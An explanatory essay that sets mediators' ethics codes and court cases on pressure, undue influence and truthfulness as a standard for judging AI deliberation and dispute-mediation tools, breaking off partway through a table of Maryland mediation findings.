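# Mediator ethics as a standard for AI deliberation and consensus tools

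## What do mediators do, and which AI tools do similar work?

In mediation, an impartial third party helps people in a dispute reach their own voluntary agreement. Divorcing parents use it to settle custody, companies use it to resolve contract disputes, and courts refer lawsuits to it hoping to avoid a trial. A mediator cannot impose an outcome, but can push people into a deal they would not otherwise have chosen, because the mediator runs the conversation, hears from each side in private, and may suggest terms. Professional bodies have written codes of conduct for mediators partly for that reason.

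AI systems have begun to do parts of a mediator's job. Some write a statement that a whole group might endorse. Others guide live discussions or intervene in disputes between buyers and sellers. Mediators' codes of ethics assume that the mediator is human, and how well they apply to software is an open question.

### An ordinary mediation

Suppose a homeowner refuses to pay a builder for a leaking roof, the builder sues, and the two try mediation before trial. *Preparing for Mediation*, a guide for litigants from the Orange County Superior Court in California, describes what would usually happen next. Everyone with authority to settle has to attend. Some mediators ask each side for a written brief beforehand, and a side may prefer to keep its brief from the opponent if it includes, for example, the range of settlement amounts it would accept.

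The mediator opens by explaining the process, their role and the confidentiality rules, and everyone signs a confidentiality agreement. Some jurisdictions prescribe part of this explanation. The Florida Administrative Code's *Standards of Conduct for Mediators* requires the mediator to tell the parties at the start that the process is consensual and that the mediator may not force a settlement on them. The homeowner and the builder then each state their case without interruption. This joint session continues, with questions in both directions, for as long as it seems useful.

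The mediator then holds a caucus, a private meeting with one party. The builder might admit there that the flashing was badly fitted, or name a sum that would settle the dispute. The mediator goes through the weak points of the builder's case, then meets the homeowner in another room to go through the weak points of the homeowner's case. Mediators treat these meetings as confidential. According to the University of Strathclyde's *What Happens at a Mediation Session*, a mediator will not pass on anything said in them without the speaker's permission.

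The two sides then exchange proposals, in caucus or in joint session. If they agree, they put the essential terms in writing and can make the document an enforceable contract. If they don't, either side can leave and the lawsuit continues. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, puts the settlement rate above 80 percent in its *Overview of Arbitration & Mediation*.

Practice has moved away from this model. Mediators once expected to do nearly everything in joint session, with private meetings as the exception. In *The Initial Mediation Session*, Wissler and Hinshaw (2022) surveyed 1,065 mediators across eight US states, mostly about the last case each had finished. The mediation began with the parties together in 71% of civil cases and 64% of family cases, and with each side in its own caucus in 26% and 33%. Whichever way it began, at least nine in ten mediators reported explaining the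 process and their role.

### Judges, arbitrators, lawyers and facilitators

*Comparing ADR Processes*, a US government guide to alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes without a trial), arranges the ways of resolving a dispute by how much control the parties keep. They keep very little in litigation, where the court controls the exchange of information and a judge or jury decides. In binding arbitration, the parties agree on the procedure, then a private decision-maker called an arbitrator finds the facts, applies the law and decides the outcome, with limited review by a court.

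In mediation, the parties make the decision and can stop at any time, but they give up control of the communication. In what the guide calls evaluative mediation, the mediator may also assess the strength of each side's case, though the parties still decide. A mediator therefore influences the result through the conversation itself, for instance through the order of topics or the wording of an offer. A judge's power is easier to see, and a losing party can appeal the judge's decision.

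A mediator, unlike a party's lawyer, works for neither side. This distinction is hard to maintain because the same people often do several of these jobs. Wissler and Hinshaw found that 88% of the mediators who usually handled civil cases had a background only in law, and that 68% had also served regularly as a judge, arbitrator or other neutral who issues decisions, recommendations or evaluations. The codes therefore warn mediators against mixing roles, and the main American code for family cases forbids them to give legal advice.

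A facilitator guides a group's discussion without deciding for it. The group may be a project team or a town meeting, and it doesn't need to have a dispute. It may finish with only a better understanding of where its members differ. Every mediator facilitates, but a facilitator may never deal with opposing claims or a signed agreement.

### What a code of conduct is

A code of conduct is a written set of rules for how members of a profession do their work. Professional associations write most codes for mediators, and courts and regulators write some. The best-known American code is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, which is meant for mediators of every kind. The American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution jointly produced the 2005 version, a revision of one that they or their predecessors prepared in 1994.

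Family mediators have their own code, the *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), or the 2025 Family Standards. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts (AFCC) drafted it over three years with the American Bar Association's family law section, using a task force of mediators, lawyers, court administrators, academics and mental health professionals. Nearly 65 people and organisations sent written comments on the draft.

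In these documents, "shall" marks a duty that leaves the mediator no choice. "Should" marks a practice that the drafters consider highly desirable and that a mediator may depart from only for very strong reasons. The 2025 Family Standards add "may" for practices left to professional judgment. Under those standards, a mediator *shall* inform participants that they can withdraw at any time, but only *should* obtain the parties' informed consent before using technology, which the standards define to include AI and large language models.

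Neither code has the force of law until a court or other regulator adopts it, and AFCC does not even require its members to follow its code. But an unadopted code can still have legal effects. The Model Standards warn that they might come to set a standard of care, the level of conduct that a court expects of a competent professional. Some authorities do adopt a code. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, for example, applies the Florida Supreme Court's rules for mediators to everyone who mediates a case pending before it, and mediators who break them face discipline. Conduct that could lose a mediator an appointment in one court may therefore only breach voluntary guidance in another.

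### Five kinds of AI tool

Much of the AI work in this area concerns deliberation, in which people discuss and weigh reasons and views before forming a judgment or deciding together. In a citizens' assembly, for example, organisers randomly select a representative group of ordinary people to discuss a public question. France, Canada and Iceland have used assemblies for major national decisions, but assemblies are slow and expensive, and confident speakers can dominate them.

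A large language model is an AI system that generates text in response to what it is given. It is first trained on text to predict the next word. Developers then train it further for particular tasks or instruct it in ordinary language, which they call prompting. Such a model appeals for deliberation because it can take in dozens of paragraphs of opinion and produce one paragraph in response, whereas earlier software could only count votes.

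That earlier software makes up the first group of tools, which map opinion. On Polis (also written Pol.is) and Remesh, participants contribute short statements and react to other people's, usually by voting. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies points of consensus and division. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that this allows very large numbers of people to take part but does little with the reasons behind their votes. The Ash Center's *The Ecosystem of Deliberative Technologies for Public Input* describes how Bowling Green, Kentucky, in planning for 2050, used Polis to collect and cluster residents' views and a Google tool, Sensemaker, to analyse them. Governments elsewhere have also used Polis, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *The Computational Democracy Project*.

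A second kind of tool writes group statements, which are meant to express what a group's members can jointly endorse. The leading example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It drafts candidate statements from participants' written opinions, selects one by predicting how each person would rank them, and revises it in response to their criticism. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, including a virtual citizens' assembly of 200. It remains experimental. Tessler, Evans and colleagues leave open whether people would take part in good faith with genuine political stakes.

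Live facilitation is a different task because the system has to join an ongoing conversation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues put language models into five-minute text chats. The 879 participants, in groups of three, were dividing a real $7,200 among charities. The researchers included no human facilitators for comparison, on the ground that hardly anyone hires a professional for a five-minute meeting, which is also the commercial case for such tools. Automated moderation is somewhat older than this experiment. Stanford's online platform for deliberative polls, which measure opinion before and after structured discussion, uses an automated moderator, and participants in a 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues rated its discussions as highly as human-moderated ones on several measures.

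The tools closest to mediation in the strict sense handle disputes between two parties. In an experiment reported in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), a person playing an online seller argues with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey, a refund and some hostile reviews. One language model reads each new message and rates from one to ten whether to intervene. If the score is above seven, a larger model writes a message. The instructions list situations in which a human mediator might also intervene, such as personal attacks, deadlock or a misunderstanding, and tell the model to be neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. After exchanging eight messages, either side can propose a deal or walk away. This too is a laboratory exercise, with paid participants playing roles.

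Finally, AI can assist a human mediator, who remains in charge. Mediators already use such tools, though the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from the people trying to regulate them. In Britain, the Family Mediation Council published its *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) because mediators kept asking how to handle these tools. The council did not assess individual products because they are too numerous and change too fast. Virginia's courts issue a quick-reference sheet, *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology*, for mediators who use AI before, during or after a session. In April 2026 UMass Amherst (2026) announced guidance for mediators, judges and arbitrators from its dispute-resolution centre and an international partner. The categories can also overlap. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could edit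 a statement drafted by the Habermas Machine before the group sees it.

### The "caucus mediator"

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues themselves compare their system to a mediator. They write that they trained the Habermas Machine to be a "caucus mediator", which they define as one who meets each discussant privately and then makes a proposal designed to be acceptable to all. Much as in the roof dispute, people tell the system in private what they think, it drafts a text that might suit everybody, and they can rank that text low or criticise it.

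The Habermas Machine keeps participants further apart than most human mediators do. Its participants never talk to each other, whereas even a mediation that opens in caucus can bring the parties together later. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call this a "rather absolute form of mediation". They see an advantage, that people may speak more frankly when nobody in the group can judge them, and a disadvantage, the loss of trust and empathy. If parties to a mediation keep the decision but give up control of the communication, participants here give up nearly all of that control, because whatever they learn during the process about the others' views reaches them in the system's wording. A standard built to restrain people who control a conversation therefore seems, if anything, more relevant to such a system than to a mediator in a joint session.

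The tools resemble mediators less in other respects. The Habermas Machine does not check facts or keep people on topic, and a group statement on the voting age does not settle a legal dispute. Polis does not hear confidences or propose terms. The AI mediator in the jersey dispute matches the human role most closely, but mediation law does not apply to it.

The human "mediators" who competed against these systems were not professionals. In the Habermas Machine study, they were participants randomly assigned to the role and given some training. In Hale and Gratch's study, they were crowdworkers who had read a page of instructions. Both groups could earn a bonus that depended on the result, in the first study for writing the statement the group preferred and in the second for a deal that realised more of the available joint gains. Under the Model Standards, a mediator should not accept a fee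 that depends on the outcome.

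## What do mediator codes require on self-determination, pressure and truthfulness?

Mediators' codes start from the principle that the parties decide. Standard I of the *Model Standards*, whose current version the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution approved in 2005, requires mediators to base every mediation on self-determination. It defines self-determination as reaching a "voluntary, uncoerced decision" through free and informed choices about the process and the outcome.

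These adjectives overlap, but a settlement can satisfy one and fail another. Suppose the mediator in the roof dispute threatens to tell the judge that the homeowner blocked a deal, and the homeowner signs to avoid that. The homeowner knew what was in the agreement but did not choose it freely. Now suppose nobody makes a threat, but the homeowner's choice is uninformed because he or she signs believing that the builder will fix future leaks, when the document releases the builder from all future claims.

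Self-determination also covers the choice of mediator, the design of the process, and the decision to take part or withdraw. If the homeowner asks to stay in the same room as the builder instead of moving to caucus, the mediator can refuse, because the drafters allow mediators to weigh the parties' wishes about process, but not about the outcome, against the duty to run a good process.

The drafters concede that a mediator "cannot personally ensure" that each party has chosen freely and with enough information. Where appropriate, the mediator should tell the parties that it is important to consult other professionals. If someone seems to have trouble following the process or the settlement options, the mediator should look for adjustments that would help. A mediator does not breach Standard I merely because a party makes a poor decision.

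Standard I.B prohibits mediators from undermining self-determination for reasons such as higher settlement rates, ego, increased fees, or pressure from court staff, program administrators, the media or others. These motives are realistic, since courts send cases to mediation partly to clear their dockets, and a mediator known for closing deals will attract more work. The standard does not define "undermine", so it is more specific about why a mediator might interfere with someone's choice than about what counts as interference.

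A computer program has no ego and collects no fee, but developers who train it to produce agreement, or judge it by how often people agree, give it an incentive similar to a mediator's interest in a high settlement rate. Standard I.B is therefore a reason to examine the tool's objective before its output.

Under Standard VI, on the quality of the process, a mediator *should* promote honesty and candor among the participants and *shall not* knowingly misrepresent any material fact or circumstance. "Material" excludes trivial inaccuracies, and "knowingly" excludes honest mistakes. The second limit is a problem for language models, which can generate a false sentence that no person intended or noticed. Read literally, the rule would excuse most such errors, although a homeowner who settles because of one is no better off than if a mediator had lied. For software, it makes more sense to ask whether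 a statement was true and whether it could have affected the decision.

### What the 2025 Family Standards add

The 2025 Family Standards split the old principle in two, with self-determination in Standard I and informed decision-making in Standard II. In the foreword to AFCC's text, the task force's reporter, Donna Erez-Navot, attributes the split to practitioners' evolving understanding of the two ideas.

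The new Standard II requires more of the mediator than the 2005 text does. The mediator *shall* structure the process so that the parties have access to enough information and knowledge to decide, and *shall* facilitate safe and accurate disclosure. The mediator isn't responsible for whether a spouse reads the bank statements, but can no longer treat a hidden pension as purely the other spouse's problem. A later standard lists withholding necessary information among the circumstances that may call for suspending or ending the mediation.

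The drafters treat time to consult and reflect as part of being informed. Before and during the mediation, the mediator should leave the parties time to consult lawyers, financial experts, therapists, religious figures or friends. Once there is a draft agreement, the mediator should advise them to have an independent attorney review it and offer them time to reflect before they sign. These are all "should" provisions, so a mediator with a very strong reason could skip them.

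The rule on pressure is shorter and stricter. The mediator "shall never pressure parties into settlement", with no exception for a generous offer or an unreasonable party. The mediator must also tell the parties that they may refuse any proposal, whether it comes from the other party, a lawyer or the mediator. Parties may especially need to hear this about the mediator's own proposals, because the mediator has usually heard both sides in private and may seem to know how the dispute should end.

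What counts as pressure is less clear. A mediator who takes a builder through the weak points of the builder's case is applying pressure in the everyday sense, but this is an ordinary part of the job. The family code does not define the term, just as the 2005 code does not define "undermine". The family code does identify conditions that make a person easier to pressure. The mediator has to meet each party separately to assess that party's capacity for self-determination, and ask about barriers such as domestic abuse, money worries, poor literacy or difficulty with technology. If the mediator believes someone is unable to take part meaningfully, the mediation should not go ahead.

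The family code does not yet have the full backing of the American Bar Association. In a foreword dated July 2025, Erez-Navot expected the association's policy-making body, the House of Delegates, to vote on it in February 2026. The American Bar Association's *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal* (2026) lists the House's actions at that meeting, and the family standards are not among them. According to AFCC, the bar association's dispute resolution section and two mediators' organisations have adopted the standards, and the foreword adds that the council of its family law section has endorsed them. The House approved the previous version in February 2001, a difference that might matter to a court choosing which text to adopt.

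### Europe, Florida and California

The *European Code of Conduct for Mediators* also protects self-determination, mainly through consent. Mediation organisations and practitioners drew it up in 2004 with the European Commission's help, and signing up is voluntary. Mediators who do so must take all appropriate measures to ensure that any agreement rests on knowing and informed consent and that every party understands its terms. The parties can leave at any time without giving a reason. Mediators must also take account of possible imbalances of power when they decide how to conduct the proceedings.

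Under Florida's Rule 10.310, which applies to certified and court-appointed mediators, a mediator may not make substantive decisions for a party, and may not "coerce or improperly influence" anyone into a decision. The rule therefore covers more than coercion, since a mediator can influence someone improperly without threatening them. It also prohibits intentionally or knowingly misrepresenting material facts. If a party cannot freely exercise self-determination for any reason, the mediator must cancel or postpone the mediation. In a note to the rule, the drafting committee accepts that mediators have different styles, provided their conduct does not compromise the parties' basic right to agree or not to agree.

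California's Rule 3.853, for court-connected mediation of general civil cases, is worded more narrowly. Mediators must tell the parties at the outset that any resolution requires their voluntary agreement, respect each participant's right to decide how far to take part, and refrain from coercing anyone to decide or to stay. The accompanying advisory comment is more useful because it gives examples. A mediator can encourage people to continue while an uncoerced agreement still seems possible, or suggest that someone get legal advice. A mediator breaks the rule by using abusive language, threatening to report a party's conduct to the court, giving an evaluation in a coercive manner, or forcing people to continue after they have said they want to stop.

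Under the California comment, a mediator cannot dictate how much people participate or require them to settle, even when a judge has ordered them to attend. Similarly, if an employer or a government required people to use an AI tool, that would not determine whether they were free to reject what it produced.

### What "undue influence" means

The Model Standards never use the phrase "undue influence", though people who write about persuasive AI often worry about it. The phrase comes from the law of contracts and wills. In plain terms, it means influence on a decision that bypasses or overrides the person's free and informed judgment.

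The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is dominated by the persuader, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies them in assuming that the persuader will not act against their welfare. Standard examples are the relationships between lawyer and client and between doctor and patient. A person who agrees to a contract because of the other party's undue influence can usually have it cancelled.

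A persuader can exert undue influence with accurate statements and a friendly manner, whereas duress requires an improper threat and misrepresentation requires something untrue. Under the Restatement's commentary, the question is whether the persuasion seriously impaired the person's free and competent exercise of judgment. Relevant circumstances include how unfair the bargain was, whether independent advice was available, and how susceptible the person was.

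A California appeals court set out a more concrete list in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime. He had just been questioned and booked, and had not slept for about forty hours, when the district superintendent and the school principal came to his apartment. They said they were trying to help him, and that the district would dismiss him and publicise the case unless he resigned immediately. He resigned, and after a court dismissed the charges, he tried to undo the resignation.

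The appeals court held that these allegations did not amount to duress, since the district had a legal right to begin dismissal proceedings, but that they could amount to undue influence. It described the usual signs of what it called overpersuasion:

- discussing the transaction at an unusual or inappropriate time, or completing it in an unusual place
- insisting on finishing at once, with extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay
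- using several persuaders against one person
- the absence of independent advisers, or a claim that there is no time to consult any

The court did not require every sign to be present, and none of them is wrongful in itself. A mediation can easily include several, since it often takes place in an unfamiliar office and runs late, and the mediator may well dwell on what a trial would cost. Having a lawyer on each side reduces the danger, which is one reason to worry more about people who take part without one.

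The idea also fits mediators awkwardly because contract law mostly concerns influence by the other party or by someone with a duty to look after the victim, and a mediator is neither. The Restatement does let a victim cancel a contract because of an outsider's undue influence, but not if the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the influence, and has already given value or relied on the deal. A builder who knew nothing of the mediator's tactics and has already fixed the roof might therefore be able to enforce the agreement. A Florida court faced a version of this problem in a divorce case.

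### Alleged coercion by a mediator: *Vitakis-Valchine v. Valchine*

Kalliope Vitakis-Valchine and David Valchine went to court-ordered mediation in August 1999. Both had lawyers, and her brother also attended. After a joint opening, the mediator put the two sides in separate rooms and went back and forth between them. After seven or eight hours, the couple signed a 23-page agreement covering alimony, pensions, property and what would happen to their frozen embryos. About a month later, Vitakis-Valchine asked the court to set it aside, alleging that Valchine, his lawyer and the mediator had coerced her.

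At the hearing, Vitakis-Valchine testified that the mediator had said a judge would never grant custody of the embryos and would order their destruction. By this account, the mediator also said that litigating over Valchine's pensions would cost $70,000 or more and that the pensions were worth only about $200 a month. The mediator then threw papers on the table, declared the effort over, and threatened to tell the judge that the settlement had failed because of Vitakis-Valchine. The mediator also said that the parties could sign now and still object to particular terms at the final hearing. Towards the end, the mediator cited a family occasion and gave everyone five minutes to finish. Vitakis-Valchine claimed to have believed everything the mediator said and to have felt there was no choice but to sign.

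The trial court refused to set the agreement aside. On appeal in 2001, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal accepted the finding that neither Valchine nor Valchine's lawyer had coerced anyone. Under ordinary Florida contract law, that would have ended the case, because improper influence had to come from one of the contracting parties. But the appeals court treated a court-ordered mediator as part of the judicial process, and therefore held that a court has inherent power to invalidate a settlement obtained by violating and abusing its mediation procedures.

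The trial court had made no findings about the mediator's conduct, so the appeals court sent the case back to determine whether the mediator had substantially violated the state's rules for mediators and whether that misconduct led to the settlement. The 2001 decision did not determine whether Vitakis-Valchine's account was true. The case is useful for its test and as an example of how several kinds of fault can occur in one mediation. The alleged threat about the judge would be coercion. The alleged assurance about objecting later would be misrepresentation if the mediator knew it was wrong. The five-minute deadline looks most like the hurry in *Odorizzi*.

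An AI tool, like a mediator, can be judged on whether it broke a rule and on whether it changed what people decided. It could break a rule without affecting anyone's decision, for example by making a false statement that everybody ignores. It could also change decisions while following every rule, since much of a mediator's job is helping people see a dispute differently. The second question is in one way easier to answer for software, because researchers can give similar groups different versions of a tool, or none, and compare what they decide. A judge has to reconstruct from testimony what a party would have done with a better-behaved mediator.

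One practitioner has complained to a committee considering revisions to the 2005 Model Standards that some mediators deliberately stretch a case across a whole day so that the parties settle when they are worn out. The suggested remedy is an explicit ban on using time or exhaustion as pressure. The 2005 text already requires mediators to promote diligence and timeliness, but it does not address this tactic. The practitioner also complained that caucus has become the default, so that parties hear each other only through the mediator. This makes it more important that the mediator accurately reports what each side has said.

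### Opinion 518 and the mediator's bluff

The fullest American guidance on that subject is *Formal Opinion 518*, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in October 2025 and which concerns lawyers who mediate. Most of the association's model rules apply only when a lawyer represents a client, but Rule 8.4(c), which prohibits dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation, applies to everything a lawyer does. The committee had to decide what that rule means for a mediator, who carries messages between people who are bargaining.

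Lawyers who negotiate for a client have considerable freedom to bluff. Rule 4.1 forbids them to make false statements of material fact, but by convention a claim about what a client would accept does not count as one. A lawyer can play down a client's willingness to compromise or overstate the strength of the case. Negotiators call this "puffing", and the committee assumes the other side knows to discount it.

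The committee concluded that a mediator does not have the same leeway, because parties do not discount what a neutral tells them. They have been told that the mediator takes no side, so they have no reason to be on guard. A statement that would be harmless exaggeration from an opponent's lawyer can therefore be deceptive when the mediator makes it. The New York State Bar Association article *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* similarly argues that parties reasonably expect an "unvarnished assessment" from a neutral, so the advocate's permission to exaggerate does not extend to mediators.

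The committee's main example is a false claim that an offer is the best the other side will make. Suppose the homeowner has offered $6,000 but told the mediator in caucus that they would pay $9,000. The homeowner's lawyer can tell the builder that $6,000 is the limit. The mediator knows this is false and cannot present it as their own statement. The mediator also cannot reveal the $9,000 figure without permission, because it came from a private session.

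The mediator can still pass on the lawyer's claim if it is clear whose claim it is. The mediator could say "The homeowner's lawyer says this is their final offer," but could not add "and I believe it," because a mediator may not lend credence to a statement they know to be false. The parties can therefore still mislead each other to the usual degree, including by bluffing through the mediator.

The committee also told mediators to be precise and to avoid any "inappropriate gloss" when they describe one side's position to the other. It did not define the phrase beyond repeating the best-offer example. The phrase plausibly covers a mediator who turns "I might consider it" into "they're nearly there", or who removes a condition because it would annoy the listener. This advice is clearly relevant to AI tools that summarise people's views for one another. Such tools cannot avoid some rewording,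 and the question is whether people would still recognise their own views in the result.

A lawyer who mediates should not claim to be working in a party's best interest, or say that a proposed settlement is in that interest. A party who hears this might rely on the mediator as they would on their own lawyer. Such statements would also create something like the relationship of trust that courts look for in undue-influence cases, without the duties that normally come with it.

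The committee allowed mediators to give truthful information, even if it makes obvious whether a deal is a good one, and to offer an opinion on how a court is likely to rule. They may not say or imply that the party should therefore settle in their own best interest. In the roof dispute, the mediator could tell the builder that a judge would probably find the flashing defective, but should leave the builder to work out what follows. The builder may hear a recommendation anyway, but the distinction still leaves the last step of reasoning to the person who has to live with the result.

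### Limits of the opinion, and how mediators reacted

Opinion 518 is advisory. The association's model rules bind lawyers only in the form each state adopts, and states have made changes. The opinion also doesn't cover mediators who are not lawyers. The Model Standards apply to them, but their ban on knowing misrepresentation is shorter and omits the opinion's reasoning about neutrality.

In a footnote to Opinion 06-439, from 2006, the American Bar Association's committee wrote that Rule 8.4(c) should not demand more truthfulness of a lawyer who mediates than of one who represents a client. That opinion dealt with lawyers who represent clients in mediation and expressly left aside the mediator's duties. In 2025 the committee quoted the sentence in a footnote and reached the opposite conclusion, without expressly withdrawing the earlier view. A mediator accused of bluffing could still cite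 the 2006 footnote, but the defence would be weak, because the footnote was an aside in an opinion about a different role and the committee addressed the question directly in 2025.

Published reactions have mostly supported the principle. Wolters Kluwer's *Ethics as the Invisible Architecture of Mediation* recommends two articles about the opinion and calls ethics fundamental to the legitimacy of mediation. One of the articles is by Norman Feit, a lawyer on the American Arbitration Association's mediation roster, who regards the principles as long established. In the association's *Avoiding Misleading Mediator Communications*, Feit asks why a formal opinion was needed. He reports an answer from two other commentators, Jeff Kichaven and Ellen Waldman, who think too many people, including former judges, now mediate without proper training, and that some volunteer opinions on the merits or tell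 parties what is good for them.

The sharpest disagreement is over the "mediator's proposal", a settlement that the mediator suggests, often as a last resort, when the two sides cannot agree. Kichaven argues that after Opinion 518 a mediator can propose only the midpoint between the last two offers, since any other figure favours one side. If the builder wants $12,000 and the homeowner offers $6,000, the midpoint is $9,000, so by this argument a proposal of $8,000 would favour the homeowner by $1,000.

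Feit replies that the midpoint is not inherently fairer than any other figure. It depends on the offers, and the mediator does not know what the case is worth to either side. If the builder had held out at $20,000, the midpoint would have been $13,000, and a mediator bound to it would have rewarded the builder for being stubborn. Feit thinks a proposal can be neutral at any figure if the mediator presents it only as a prediction of what both sides might accept for their own reasons. This argument seems better, because Opinion 518 restricts what a mediator may falsely claim or imply about a proposal but does not say how to calculate the figure.

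Feit advises putting a mediator's proposal in writing, stating that it does not reflect the mediator's opinion of the merits, and telling the parties to evaluate it with their own lawyers. Such proposals are usually "double blind", meaning no party learns how another responded unless everyone accepts. A party can therefore accept without weakening its position if the deal fails. An AI-written group statement resembles a mediator's proposal when the system selects it by predicting what people will endorse. The statement is then an estimate of what people will accept, but they may read it as a finding about what is right or reasonable.

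For everyday messages, Feit recommends "looping", in which the mediator repeats a message back to the speaker, confirms it, and records it before passing it on. A joint session removes much of the risk, because the parties speak for themselves. Feit's advice also applies to the homeowner's private $9,000. A mediator who is asked whether the homeowner would go higher should point to the duty of confidentiality and avoid a misleading answer. Feit writes in the introduction that a mediator should never "even convey" a statement known to be false. This is stricter than the opinion, which permits a mediator to convey one accurately, with its source. Feit's later advice on hard-line offers is consistent with the opinion.

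### Questions to put to an AI tool

These rules assume the mediator is a person with motives and knowledge, so they need some adapting to apply to software. The adapted rules yield six questions.

1. Can people refuse? Each participant should be able to leave, or reject any proposal, including one that the tool wrote, and should know this beforehand. The Model Standards protect withdrawal, and the 2025 Family Standards add the duty to tell the parties that they can turn down the mediator's own suggestions.

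2. Do they have enough information and time? Under Standard II of the family code, people need access to the facts that bear on their decision, a chance to get advice, and time to reflect before committing themselves. They also need to know enough about the tool to consent to its use.

3. How does the tool change what people decide? Some influence is legitimate, such as a clearer account of the options. Threats, false urgency and wearing people down are not. Florida's ban on improper influence, and the signs of overpersuasion in *Odorizzi*, help to tell them apart. *Vitakis-Valchine* adds the need to check whether the conduct actually led to the result.

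4. What did its developers build it to achieve? Standard I.B makes settlement rates and fees suspect as reasons for interfering with a party's choice. For software, the counterparts are the training objective, the instructions, the measure of success and the interests of whoever pays for the tool.

5. Is what it tells people true, and does it report their views faithfully? This combines the rule against misrepresentation with Opinion 518's warning about gloss. A false statement counts against the tool even if nobody intended it, and so does a summary that makes a position sound softer or closer to agreement than it is.

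6. Does it favour anyone? Standard II of the Model Standards requires freedom from favoritism, bias and prejudice. An even split between opposing demands does not prove that a tool meets this standard, and an uneven one does not prove that it fails.

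## How well do human mediators keep to these rules?

Human mediators depart from their codes, sometimes in ways that neither party notices. Judging an AI tool against the codes alone therefore holds it to a standard that real mediators may not meet. Experiments with AI don't provide a better baseline, because the human mediators in them were not professionals. Evidence about working mediators is limited, partly because mediation is confidential, and comes mainly from tape recordings, observers who sat in on court mediations, and surveys of the parties.

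### A mediator who favoured one outcome

In *Selective Facilitation*, Greatbatch and Dingwall (1989) studied recordings of 45 sessions from a British divorce mediation service. The sessions covered 15 cases and three mediators, all experienced social workers. The article follows about thirteen minutes of one case line by line.

The couple, Paul and Hazel, had two children under five. They had agreed on custody, visits and support payments, but not on what to do with their two houses. Hazel and the children lived in one, and tenants rented the other. Paul was staying with a sister and wanted to sell both houses so that each spouse could buy somewhere new. Hazel wanted to keep the family home.

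The mediator asked Paul whether he could live in the rented house, and then whether he could get the tenants out, instead of asking him and Hazel to each explain their plan. Paul answered that the rent paid for insurance policies. Hazel had earlier called the same policies an obstacle to selling, but the mediator did not pursue the point now that it counted against Paul moving in. Paul also said the rented house was worth much less than the family home. The mediator suggested that Hazel might be entitled to a larger share because her father had paid off the mortgage, an argument Hazel declined to make. The mediator then described one house each as "a possible division".

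The mediator never explored what would happen if the couple sold both houses. Paul objected that he could not afford the support payments while Hazel stayed in the family home, and that the strain would affect the children. The mediator replied that he was "not proposing to take their home away", which Paul could hardly contradict. The mediator then asked Hazel, but not Paul, whether she would try going ahead with the payments and deciding about the houses later, and offered to write up a summary.

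Greatbatch and Dingwall call this selective facilitation. The mediator keeps opening up discussion of one option and never of the other. Ordinary meeting management, such as keeping people to the topic, is different because it aims at an orderly conversation and not at a particular result. Selective facilitation is hard to prove from any single remark because the preference shows up only over the whole conversation. If Paul had complained, the mediator could have said that each remark only summarised his position or raised a possibility.

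This mediator made no threats and told no obvious lies, so most of the rules on pressure would not prohibit what happened. Paul could refuse, and he agreed only that a letter might help. The remark about the children's home comes close to the "inappropriate gloss" that Opinion 518 warns against, because it presented a wish to sell as a threat to the children. The clearest problem is impartiality, since the mediator considered only one spouse's plan.

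The mediator's conduct helped the children and the spouse whom most people would regard as the weaker party, and Greatbatch and Dingwall do not call it unethical. They also don't claim that the case would have ended differently if the mediator had explored a sale. Steering requires a change in what people decide, so the recording is evidence only of an attempt. They report that the mediators in the wider set of recordings "regularly exerted pressure in favor of some options and against others". In another case from the same project, Dingwall had found a mediator talking one party out of an offer that the other would have accepted. Three mediators at one service in the 1980s are too few to establish how common this is, but they do show that trained people with good intentions do it.

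Greatbatch and Dingwall consider influence a problem when the parties cannot see it, or when the mediator's goals are personal and nobody can hold the mediator to account for them. By that test, a mediator who openly argued for keeping the children in their home would be less objectionable than this one.

### What observers counted in Maryland

Lorig Charkoudian led two studies for Maryland's Administrative Office of the Courts in which researchers sat in on mediations and classified what the mediator said and did. *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016) covers 116 small claims cases, some of them handled in settlement conferences. *What Works in Child Access Mediation* (2016) covers 134 custody cases. Before the fieldwork, the researchers practised until their classifications agreed at least 80 percent of the time.

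The parties answered questions before and after the session and again some months later, and the researchers checked court records for the following year. Charkoudian used statistical analysis to find which techniques mediators tended to use together. This produced three groups in the small claims study and four in the custody study:

- eliciting, which means asking the parties for solutions, summarising them, and asking how they would work
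- reflecting, which means saying back the emotions and interests a party has expressed
- offering the mediator's own opinions and solutions
- directing, found only in the custody study, which covers setting rules for behaviour, explaining one party's position to the other, and supporting one side

Charkoudian then estimated how the share of each technique and the time spent in caucus related to the results. The estimates adjust for other differences between cases, such as the parties' attitudes beforehand and whether anyone had ever called the police.

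In both studies, about 6 percent of the mediators' coded actions promoted a solution that had not come from the parties. Another 14 percent expressed an opinion, defined broadly enough to include comments about mediation itself. In the custody study, mediators who described their style as evaluative handled only 2 percent of the cases, so mediators who don't think of themselves as evaluative evidently still give opinions and propose terms. Mediators almost never openly supported one side.

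Few parties felt that the mediator had pressured them to agree. On a scale from one (strong disagreement) to five (strong agreement), their ratings of this claim averaged 1.97 in small claims cases and 1.81 in custody cases. The statement that the parties had together controlled the decisions averaged about 3.75 in both. The table lists the statistically significant relationships and marks the rest "no clear link".

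| Technique | Small claims: sense of control | Small claims: agreement | Custody: sense of control | Custody: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting | Less pressure and control by the mediator, more joint control | More likely | More joint control and understanding | More likely |
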